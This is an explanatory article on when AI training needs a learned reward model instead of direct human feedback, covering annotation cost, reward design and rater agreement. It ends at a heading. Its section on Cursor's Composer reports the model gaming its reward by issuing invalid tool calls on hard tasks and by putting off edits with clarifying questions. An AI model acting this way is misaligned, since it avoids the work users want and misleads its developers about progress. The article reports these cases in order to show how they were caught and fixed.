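# When human feedback is costly or noisy enough to need a learned proxy model

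## Human feedback and the models that stand in for it

Human feedback is any information a person gives about a system's behaviour, such as a star rating, a choice between two outputs, a correction, a demonstration of the task, or an act like accepting a suggestion. Developers train AI systems on this feedback when they cannot define a good output in code. For example, they might use it to train a system to write tactful emails, because most people can recognise a tactful email but nobody has a formula for writing one.

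A developer can train a system directly on people's answers, which is direct use, or train a second model, called a learned proxy, to predict what people would say. The proxy's predictions then replace people's answers for most of the training. The developer can query the proxy as often as they like, but it also makes mistakes that people would not have made.

### Policy and reward

A customer-support team might use a system that drafts replies to incoming messages. A member of staff then sends each draft, edits it or throws it away.

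Reinforcement learning trains a system like this one by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number, called the reward, for how well it went, and changes to get higher rewards. The system in training is called the policy because it is a rule for choosing outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For the reply drafter, the situation is the customer's message and the action is a whole draft. Because the policy assigns probabilities to drafts, the same message can get a different draft on each run, which makes it possible to compare drafts.

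Training runs for thousands of rounds, each of which works roughly as follows. The policy writes several drafts, and each one gets a reward. For each draft, the training program works out which small changes to the policy's parameters would make that draft more likely. It then moves the parameters in that direction if the draft scored above average, and in the opposite direction if it scored below, with bigger moves for scores further from the average.

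Textbook reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of actions. In a game, each move changes the next position, and the reward may arrive fifty moves later. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the usual set-up for language models is simpler because each episode consists of one prompt and one completed text, which receives a single reward. The policy also starts as a language model that can already write, so training adjusts an existing skill.

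A support email has no built-in score, as a game does, so the reward has to come from people. A person could score every draft, but Kaufmann and colleagues say this is usually impractical. It takes too much effort, and training has to stop while it waits for each score. People also find it hard to score consistently, so a 7 on Monday may not mean the same as a 7 on Friday.

### Kinds of feedback

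In a rating, a person scores one output on its own. Lambert gives a typical scale from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). In a comparison, a person sees two or more outputs for the same message and says which is better. Some interfaces offer five grades, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while others use eight grades to rule out ties. Training commonly discards the grades and keeps only which output won. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people generally find comparisons easier to supply than ratings, since they can judge one output against another. But each comparison carries little information. It doesn't show whether the preferred output won on tone, accuracy or length, so a model can easily learn the wrong reason.

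A correction provides more information. When a support agent rewrites the second paragraph of a draft, the edit shows where the fault was and provides a fix. A developer can also treat it as a comparison in which the edited version was preferred to the original. A demonstration provides still more information, because the agent writes the entire reply without a draft. Demonstrations take the most work, and only someone who can do the job can provide them.

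People also give feedback without meaning to, while doing something else. The agent who sends a draft unchanged, for example, is just trying to clear a queue. Estimates of how common this feedback is differ between studies. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. They found that 26.5% of the messages were renewed attempts that carried some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. *WildReward* (2026) classified 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection as neutral and 17% as negative.

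The two counts are further apart than they look, because Jin and colleagues included opening messages, which cannot contain feedback. Without those messages, their share of renewed attempts rises to about 36% of follow-ups, double what *WildReward* found. This is probably because Jin and colleagues counted users who merely refined or clarified a request, while *WildReward* counted only explicit reactions. In both, praise makes up only 1% to 2% of follow-ups. A system that learns from ordinary use will therefore receive mostly complaints, and *WildReward* notes that some are unjustified, as when a user objects to a correct refusal.

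### Direct use

In direct use, a person's own answer to an output becomes the training signal for that output. For the reply drafter the steps are short:

1. The current policy drafts replies to real messages.
2. Staff send, edit or discard them.
3. A fixed rule turns each of those acts into a reward.
4. The training program updates the policy, and the new version goes back to the staff.

The code editor Cursor has run this loop on a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In their simplified account, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing one is better than showing nothing only when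 p is above 25%. No separate model predicts acceptance, although the policy presumably estimates it internally.

This kind of training needs on-policy feedback, meaning feedback on outputs from the current version of the policy. Acceptances collected before an update apply to the previous version, so Cursor had to release each new version and gather fresh reactions to it, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Jackson and colleagues compared it with the previous model and not with one trained through a proxy, so the figures show that using human feedback directly can work, but not whether a proxy would have done better.

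Developers can use human feedback directly even without a live product. They can collect comparisons once and train the policy on them, raising the probability of the preferred draft relative to the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. Lambert describes these methods as taking training steps on the preference data itself, without a reward model. The data become outdated as the policy changes, unless someone collects more.

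### A learned proxy

The commonest learned proxy is a reward model, which gives each output a score that training then tries to raise. Building one for the reply drafter adds a stage:

1. The policy writes two drafts for each of, say, 5,000 messages, and staff pick the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices.
3. The policy writes new drafts, as many as the computing budget allows, and the reward model scores every one.
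4. The training program updates the policy towards higher scores.
5. From time to time staff compare drafts from the newer policy, and the developer refits the reward model.

People have answered 5,000 questions here, while the policy may have learned from a million scores.

Step 2 needs a way to get from choices to scores, since nobody gave the drafts a number. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each draft a score r and makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend on the difference:

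```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))
```

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the gap matters, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

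Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher than B. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger. The method still works when people disagree. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, which is smaller than it would be without the minority's choices.

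The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it reads a message and a draft and outputs one number. That number only predicts how people would judge the draft, so a policy trained hard against it can produce drafts that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. Over-optimisation is training past the point where real quality stops improving, even though the proxy's score still rises. Developers commonly guard against it by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

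A proxy can also supply feedback where people gave none. Jin and colleagues tried two ways of learning from conversations. In the first, the model rewrote its reply to address a user's complaint and was trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second needed no complaint. The model wrote 64 replies to a request, and a reward model, given a summary of that user's past preferences, picked the best and the worst to train on. The complaint-based method also used the reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original. Working systems often combine human feedback with a proxy in this way.

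### An AI judge

An AI judge is a general language model instructed to assess outputs. It may not have been given any human answers about the task. The developer writes a prompt that describes a good support reply, adds the customer's message and two drafts, and asks for a verdict. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt of this sort, which instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then choose A, B or a tie. It also instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, since both tend to bias verdicts. The verdicts can then serve as comparisons for training either the policy or a reward model.

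The line between prompted judges and learned proxies has blurred. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts the field into off-the-shelf judges without task-specific training, reward models that output only a score, and generative reward models, which write out a judgement before stating a preference. The choice between people and models depends on where the judgement came from. A model trained on the support team's own choices is a learned proxy, even if it also writes fluent explanations. If the model has only a prompt to work from, it can reflect the team's preferences only as far as someone has managed to put them into words.

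### Where the proxy idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an early case for the learned proxy in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. He used the example of a question-answering system trained on a database of human answers. This training gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, even where plain, mechanical wording would be better. Having people score the system's own answers avoids both problems, but those scores fit only the current system, and collecting new ones as it changes is expensive.

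Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict human ratings and using it to train the question-answerer while both kept learning. He left open whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them, but he saw an advantage in comparisons because they remain usable as the system improves, without the constant readjustment that a scoring scale needs.

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the idea famous with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari video games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent learned from the reward model. The team used the Bradley-Terry formula but assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted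 chance that a person chooses the higher-scored clip never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in scores, so a careless click distorts the reward model's scores less.

People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions and took 3 to 5 seconds to compare a typical pair of clips. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Agents also learned behaviours for which no score existed, including a simulated backflip that took 900 comparisons and less than an hour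 of human time.

When the team fitted the reward model only once, on early clips, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. The early clips contained nothing like the play that the reward model was now scoring.

The agents in these experiments were small networks trained from scratch, whereas today's developers start with language models that can already do most of the task. Christiano and colleagues used a proxy because they considered direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. That was true of a simulated robot, because people had to be paid to watch it. It is much less true of Cursor, because its users look at the suggestions anyway.

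### What an assessment has to find out

Whether the reply drafter needs a proxy therefore depends on facts about the staff and their work, which a developer can go and check:

- How much effort does an answer take? Sending or discarding a draft costs the staff nothing extra. Comparing two long replies to a legal complaint could take up a good part of a morning.
- How much error is in the answers, and of what kind? Random error varies from answer to answer and averages out as answers accumulate. Systematic error leans the same way each time, so more answers do not cure it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, and that data from AI models are the other way round.
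- Who should choose the examples? The system can select a draft and ask about it, which is a query, or staff can speak up about whatever they notice, which gives user-chosen examples. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, warn against reading the two alike: an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to mark a very good or very bad reply, and silence may mean consent.
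- Can people do the task without help, or at least check the result? They can judge a simulated backflip that they could never perform, but a support agent may approve a confident answer about tax law without being able to tell that it is wrong.

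## What a human answer costs in time, money and attention

A developer who asks someone to judge a draft reply uses that person's time and concentration, pays any wage for that time, and waits for the answer. The time, concentration, wage and delay can vary independently. A thumbs-up may take one second but reach the training program a month later, and a user may work hard on a correction that costs the developer nothing.

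### A million judgements

Training a policy can easily use a million rewards. If people supplied all of them, at 10 seconds each, the work would take about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half full-time for one person. At $0.10 to $0.70 per judgement, it would cost between $100,000 and $700,000.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people compared pairs of model responses for a family of reward models. Each pair took them between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. The slow pairs presumably included those with factual claims, which annotators had to look up in a search engine. At 5 minutes each, a million pairs would take about 83,000 hours.

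The prices are only loosely related to the times. Ten seconds for $0.10 is $36 an hour, while 5 minutes for $0.70 is $8.40 an hour, so the quoted prices are probably averages over many pairs. A developer can get a better estimate by timing a small pilot and multiplying the time per answer by the hourly wage. At $12 an hour, a 10-second answer costs about 3 cents and a 5-minute answer costs $1, excluding recruitment, training and checks.

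Collecting the pairs took longer than the hours of work would suggest. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over about nine months. Even if every pair had taken the full 5 minutes, 3,000 of them would have taken only 250 hours a week, or about 13 hours each for a team of 19. Other duties, checks and discarded pairs presumably took up the rest of their time. At that pace, a million pairs would take between six and ten years, and the policy that wrote the responses would no longer be in use by then.

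### Reading takes most of the time

Long outputs take longer to judge because someone has to read them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a source document, a deliberately difficult question about it and two long answers from a language model. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes. At that rate, a million choices would take about 116,000 hours.

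In a fuller version of the task, annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked boxes to explain why. They marked about five passages per answer, nearly all of them disliked, yet the task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the plain comparison. CH-Wang and colleagues think this is because people already had to read closely and work out their reasons to choose an answer.

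A plain comparison gives one pair of texts, a better one and a worse one. If the annotator also marks the bad passages, a language model can rewrite them one at a time, and each new version forms a pair with the version before it. Including the original comparison, this gives about 10.4 pairs from a single sitting.

CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, because some may teach the model more than others. They trained copies of a small Llama model on different kinds of data and had people compare the results. A model trained on 277 step-by-step rewrites scored 155 points higher than one trained on 277 plain comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 71% of the time. Using all 1,303 rewrites added just 14 more points, so the benefit came mostly from the kind of pair rather than the number. The size of the benefit is uncertain because it rests on 263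 human judgements and the training procedures differed slightly. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between plain comparisons and the full set of rewrites runs from 4 to 247 points.

For long outputs, a developer should usually ask for more than a verdict. A support agent who has just read a three-page complaint and two draft replies needs only a few more seconds to point to the sentence that is wrong. If the developer asked another agent to find it later, they would have to pay for all the reading again.

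### Which answers tire people

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) looked at effort as well as time. In the study, 144 people gave feedback, half on a simulated lunar lander and half on one-word captions for photographs. Each person gave four kinds: demonstrations, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices between two outputs, and marks on the best part of a single output. To mark the best part, participants used a slider to select a section of the lander's flight, or selected the squares of the photograph that best justified the caption.

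In both tasks, people rated marking as the most demanding, frustrating and needlessly complex kind of feedback, and it took them the longest. Ratings and demonstrations were among the easiest. Comparisons took longer than either in the lander task, where people had to watch two flights.

The tasks were very different, so this does not necessarily contradict the 9% figure. Looking at a photograph with a one-word caption takes a moment, so nearly all the effort goes into marking it, whereas reading a long document takes much more effort than marking it. The 9% figure also measures only time, and CH-Wang's annotators may have found the highlighting more tiring than the small increase in time would imply.

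Demonstrations are also not easy in every task. Participants only had to fly the lander for a short while or type one word, which is much easier than writing a whole support email. They preferred giving demonstrations on the lander, but preferred giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the captions.

Koppol and colleagues also tried to measure mental load without asking participants to rate it. Participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the assumption that people react more slowly when they are thinking harder. On the caption task, people reacted fastest while marking, which they had rated the hardest activity. The researchers suggest that marking took so long that people had more chances to notice the circle. Time spent on the main task matched people's effort ratings better than reaction time did, so a developer can use it as a rough first measure of load.

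### Information per second

A quick answer is a bad bargain if the system learns almost nothing from it. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, therefore compare kinds of question by their information rate:

```
information rate = expected information from the answer (bits)
                   / expected time to give it (seconds)
```

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information on average, and it provides that much only when both answers are equally likely. If the system is already 90% sure what the person will say, the average is at most 0.47 bits. A question with more possible answers can provide more than one bit. The developer can also measure information per dollar of pay or per unit of mental effort instead of per second.

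The researchers tested the idea on a system that learns whether words such as "healthy" and "scary" have positive or negative connotations. They compared three kinds of question by counting how many answers the system needed to reach 75% accuracy. For each kind, the system selected the words predicted to be most informative. The last column multiplies the number of answers by the time per answer.

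| Question | Possible answers | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word as positive or negative | 2 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive (or most negative) of four words and label it | 8 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 120 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than labelling but saves only 42% of the time, because each answer takes about four times as long. Picking one word from four turns out slightly quicker overall, even though a pick can provide at most 3 bits and a ranking up to 6.9. (The paper's own table gives 4.3 bits for the ranking, which doesn't fit its formula.)

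When people picked from ten words, the system learned more per answer than when they picked from three, but less per minute. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues calculated that ranking ten words would give the highest information rate with their interface. They report that choosing questions by information rate cut total learning time by more than 57% compared with labelling. When they assumed different response times, the best question became a pick from two words, so the result depends heavily on the interface.

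The comparison also depends on times that nobody measured. The researchers timed people on lists of two to eight words, and simulated the answers from existing word ratings. The time for ranking ten words is therefore an extrapolation. The 4.4 seconds for labelling one word appears to be another, since it equals the average of the two fitted lines when both are extended to a single word. If people could label a single word in under 2.3 seconds, 1,310 labels would take less time than 468 picks, and labelling would be the fastest of the three question types in the table.

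A developer can avoid this problem by timing how long people take to answer each kind of question it is considering, including the dullest. For the reply drafter, the developer might collect a few hundred ratings, comparisons and marked-up drafts, train on each set separately, and work out how many minutes of staff time each set needed to reach the same quality.

### Feedback people give anyway

All these people stopped what they were doing to answer questions. When feedback is a by-product of ordinary work, each answer takes almost no extra time, so even a click that carries very little information is worth collecting.

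Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion model, works this way. It receives 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrive during each training step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Many produce no visible suggestion, but if one in ten did, Cursor would still collect at least 2.5 million reactions per step. Paying for that many judgements at $0.10 each, the lowest price in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, would cost $250,000 per step.

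In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one earns −0.25. One acceptance makes up for three rejections, so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A hundred suggestions with a 40% chance of acceptance earn 15 points on average, and a hundred with a 10% chance lose 15.

A developer can set any threshold t in the same way, by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The average reward is then p − t, where p is the chance of acceptance. If a wrong suggestion is very distracting, t should be high. Jackson and colleagues note that their actual reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and make another suggestion.

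The penalty for rejection reflects the fact that rejecting a bad suggestion briefly breaks the programmer's concentration, even though the company pays nobody to do it. The training method also relies on some randomness in the model's behavior, so users see a few suggestions that the model would otherwise have ranked lower.

The new model showed 21% fewer suggestions, but its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model showed. Merely withholding weak suggestions would normally lose a few acceptances too, so either the new model withheld almost nothing that users wanted, or the suggestions it did show had improved.

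### A filter that predicts acceptance

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, seems to have used a small predictive model to limit unwanted suggestions. Thakkar (2022), in *copilot internals*, reverse-engineered the code that Copilot installs on a programmer's computer and found a logistic regression, a simple formula that combines facts into a probability. Its 11 inputs included the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the probability was below 15%, Copilot didn't request a suggestion from its language model.

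Some of the weights are easy to understand. A closing round bracket before the cursor had a weight of −0.999 and an opening one had a weight of 0.932, since an opening bracket means the programmer still has something to write. Changing the closing bracket to an opening one, with everything else the same, would raise a score of 15% to about 55%.

GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* confirms that Copilot had "enhanced contextual filtering", but outside evidence doesn't show what the filter learned to predict. Jackson and colleagues guess that it predicted whether the user would accept a suggestion. If so, it was a very small learned proxy, although Copilot used it to decide when to make suggestions, not to train the model that wrote them.

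The main difference from Cursor's method is that Copilot's filter decided before any suggestion existed, so it could prevent a bad suggestion but couldn't improve it, whereas Cursor changed the model that writes the suggestions. The filter was much cheaper to run, since it needed 11 facts and saved the computing cost of every request it blocked. It would also suit a developer who can't retrain the main model. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two methods, so it isn't clear which gives programmers better suggestions for the same expense.

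Thakkar found that Copilot also checked whether accepted code was still there after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes. It counted the code as still present if the programmer had changed less than about half of it. An acceptance shows only that a suggestion looked right at first glance. Whether the code is still there after ten minutes is better evidence of its usefulness, and checking requires nothing extra except the wait.

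### A new model every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar training loop for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks by editing files and running commands. Someone may need several minutes to see whether its work is any good, so an acceptance key is no longer enough. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how they turn users' later behaviour into rewards:

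1. The current version of Composer works for users and produces billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and a set of rules converts those responses into rewards.
3. The training program updates the model.
4. The new version takes a series of automatic tests, to catch any sudden loss of ability.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users and starts again.

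The whole loop takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the feedback on-policy, or nearly so.

Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated programming environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to reproduce. Using real users avoids the errors that a model of them, another learned proxy, would introduce.

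Cursor tested the results by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The model is also old, since Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 have followed it, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. All the results for Tab and Composer are Cursor's own figures. SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*).

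Another drawback of learning from use is that feedback arrives only after somebody has used the model. Even a company with millions of users therefore needs other ways to judge a new version, such as the automatic tests in step 4. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes checks on a newer Copilot model that include running the code it writes, having an AI judge score it, and asking internal developers to try different models side by side.

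### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail.

If training discards examples that contain a broken command, a model can learn to issue broken commands on hard tasks. Suppose a success has a reward of 1 and a failure has a reward of −1. Attempting a task with a 20% chance of success then has an average reward of −0.6, while a broken command gets no reward, which is better. Training makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't discourage broken commands, so these gradually replace real attempts on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

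The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to spot because asking was often good behaviour, as users do want questions when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward eventually made another question worse than attempting the edit, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall while monitoring that rate, and changed the reward.

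Both problems resemble Cursor Tab's option of showing nothing. Cursor deliberately gave this option a reward of 0, because Tab should show nothing when a suggestion would probably be wrong. In Composer, the company created similar options by accident. Before training on users' behaviour, a developer can look for such options by listing everything the policy might do, including crashing, refusing, asking a question and doing nothing, and working out the reward for each.

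Neither case used a reward model. Cursor used reactions from real users, but it still needed rules to turn those reactions into numbers, and the policy exploited gaps in the rules. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulation, and that each case works like a bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet, and it failed in both cases. Cursor discovered the second failure by watching a separate measurement, not the reward.

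### When cheap feedback is enough

The case for adding a reward model to Cursor Tab is weak, because its users already provide fast, cheap and plentiful feedback without a reward model's prediction errors. The case may become stronger for Composer, whose users currently respond within about an hour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Responses would then be fewer and arrive later, although each would be more informative because it would concern a finished piece of work.

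The reply drafter's feedback is also free and usually arrives within minutes, but there may be too little of it. A team that handles 2,000 messages a day would need 34 years to match the 25 million requests that Cursor Tab receives during one training step. The drafter could probably learn from far fewer, since a support team's messages vary less than the world's code. But Cursor found the signal from Composer's users so noisy that it needed large batches to see any progress, and a small team may need months to collect a batch that size.

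## Random error, bias and disagreement in human answers

When two support agents compare the same pair of draft replies and choose different ones, the cause may be random error, such as a tired agent clicking the wrong draft. Or they may differ in taste, with one preferring a warm reply and the other a brief one. A whole team can also share a systematic error, or bias, such as tending to choose the longer draft because it looks more thorough, even when it contains a mistake. Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random error, but it does not remove systematic error or differences of taste.

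A developer can tell these causes apart with three tests on a small share of the items:

| Cause | Ask the same person again | Ask other people | Compare with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers change | Answers differ | Mistakes fall on both sides |
| Shared systematic error | Answers stay the same | Answers mostly match | Mistakes lean one way |
| Difference of taste | Answers stay the same | Answers differ | No known answer exists |

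### Asking the same person again

People don't always prefer the same reply when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, so the overall rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

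Asking people to explain their choices is a poor substitute for this test. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and then justify some of their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the reply they had rejected. People failed to point out the switch 91% of the time, and many praised details of the rejected reply. This shows that people can write a sensible reason for a choice they never made, though it doesn't show that their original choices were random.

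### Measuring agreement between people

The simplest measure of agreement is the raw agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same answer. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who chose between two drafts by flipping coins would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
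```

Suppose two agents judge 10 pairs, each chooses draft A six times, and they agree on eight pairs. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

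In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers each judged 50 pairs of texts per task. They agreed 80% of the time on helpfulness (kappa 0.58) and 60% of the time on summaries (kappa 0.21). Kappa was low for summaries because they would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. A developer should therefore report raw agreement as well.

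Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

```
alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement
```

The expected disagreement is calculated from everyone's pooled answers. The two agents above gave 20 answers, 12 for A and 8 for B, so two answers drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19) = 0.505. They actually disagreed on 20% of pairs, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.2 / 0.505 = 0.60. Alpha also works with more than two people, missing answers, and rating scales on which 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

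A single agreement figure still may not show what people disagree about. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and reached an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had dropped a sixth annotator for agreeing less with the rest, but that person may have had unusual preferences as well as, or instead of, being careless. Interfaces without a tie option force people to choose even when they would call a tie, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of the resulting answers reflect no preference.

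### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can also give a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two raters each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

```
agreement = p² + (1 − p)²
p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2
```

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early chatbot, reports agreement of about 63%, which gives a probability p of about 0.76 that a rater is right. A majority vote of three such raters is right when at least two of them are, so its accuracy is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.85. A majority vote of five reaches about 0.90.

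The table repeats the calculation for Banerjee's two tasks and for the labellers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these labellers agreed 72.6% of the time.

| Raters | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | 60% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
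| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| InstructGPT labellers | 72.6% | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | 80% | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Banerjee and colleagues describe Anthropic's 63% figure as agreement between annotators, but the 2022 paper compared Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers, and the two groups may not have been equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean that the crowdworkers were right 66% of the time. A majority of three crowdworkers would then be right about 74% of the time, and a majority of five about 78%.

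The formula also applies to one person asked the same questions twice. If they repeat 68% of their choices, p is 0.80, so an answer matches their settled view four times in five.

### When voting doesn't help

The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard. Suppose instead that all raters get the same 26% of pairs right and answer the other 74% by coin toss. Two raters still agree 63% of the time (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5), but a majority vote is right only 63% of the time, however many raters vote, because extra coin tosses add no information.

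Three votes per pair aren't enough to tell these two situations apart, since both produce unanimous votes on 44.5% of pairs. With five votes, about 34% of pairs split three to two if every rater is right 76% of the time on every pair, compared with about 46% in the coin-toss case. A developer who plans to rely on majority votes should therefore collect five answers on a few hundred pairs and count the three-to-two splits.

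Contested items are a different problem, because people who disagree with the majority needn't have made a mistake. If 60% of customers like informal replies and 40% dislike them, a large enough vote will nearly always favour informality, but only because that group is bigger.

Majority voting makes answers less accurate when raters share a bias. If each rater has only a 40% chance of spotting a confident falsehood, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, though they could have checked the links by clicking them. Wu recalls a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

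The link is dead and the stockings are the same, so both cases have a known answer. A developer can test for such errors by planting similar items among the real ones, such as a draft with a false refund deadline, or the same pair shown twice with left and right swapped. Agreement checks won't reveal these errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that they may also miss biases caused by working conditions, because people who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction. Planted items help only where somebody knows the right answer, and people can't be relied on to notice errors outside their expertise.

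### How much disagreement is taste?

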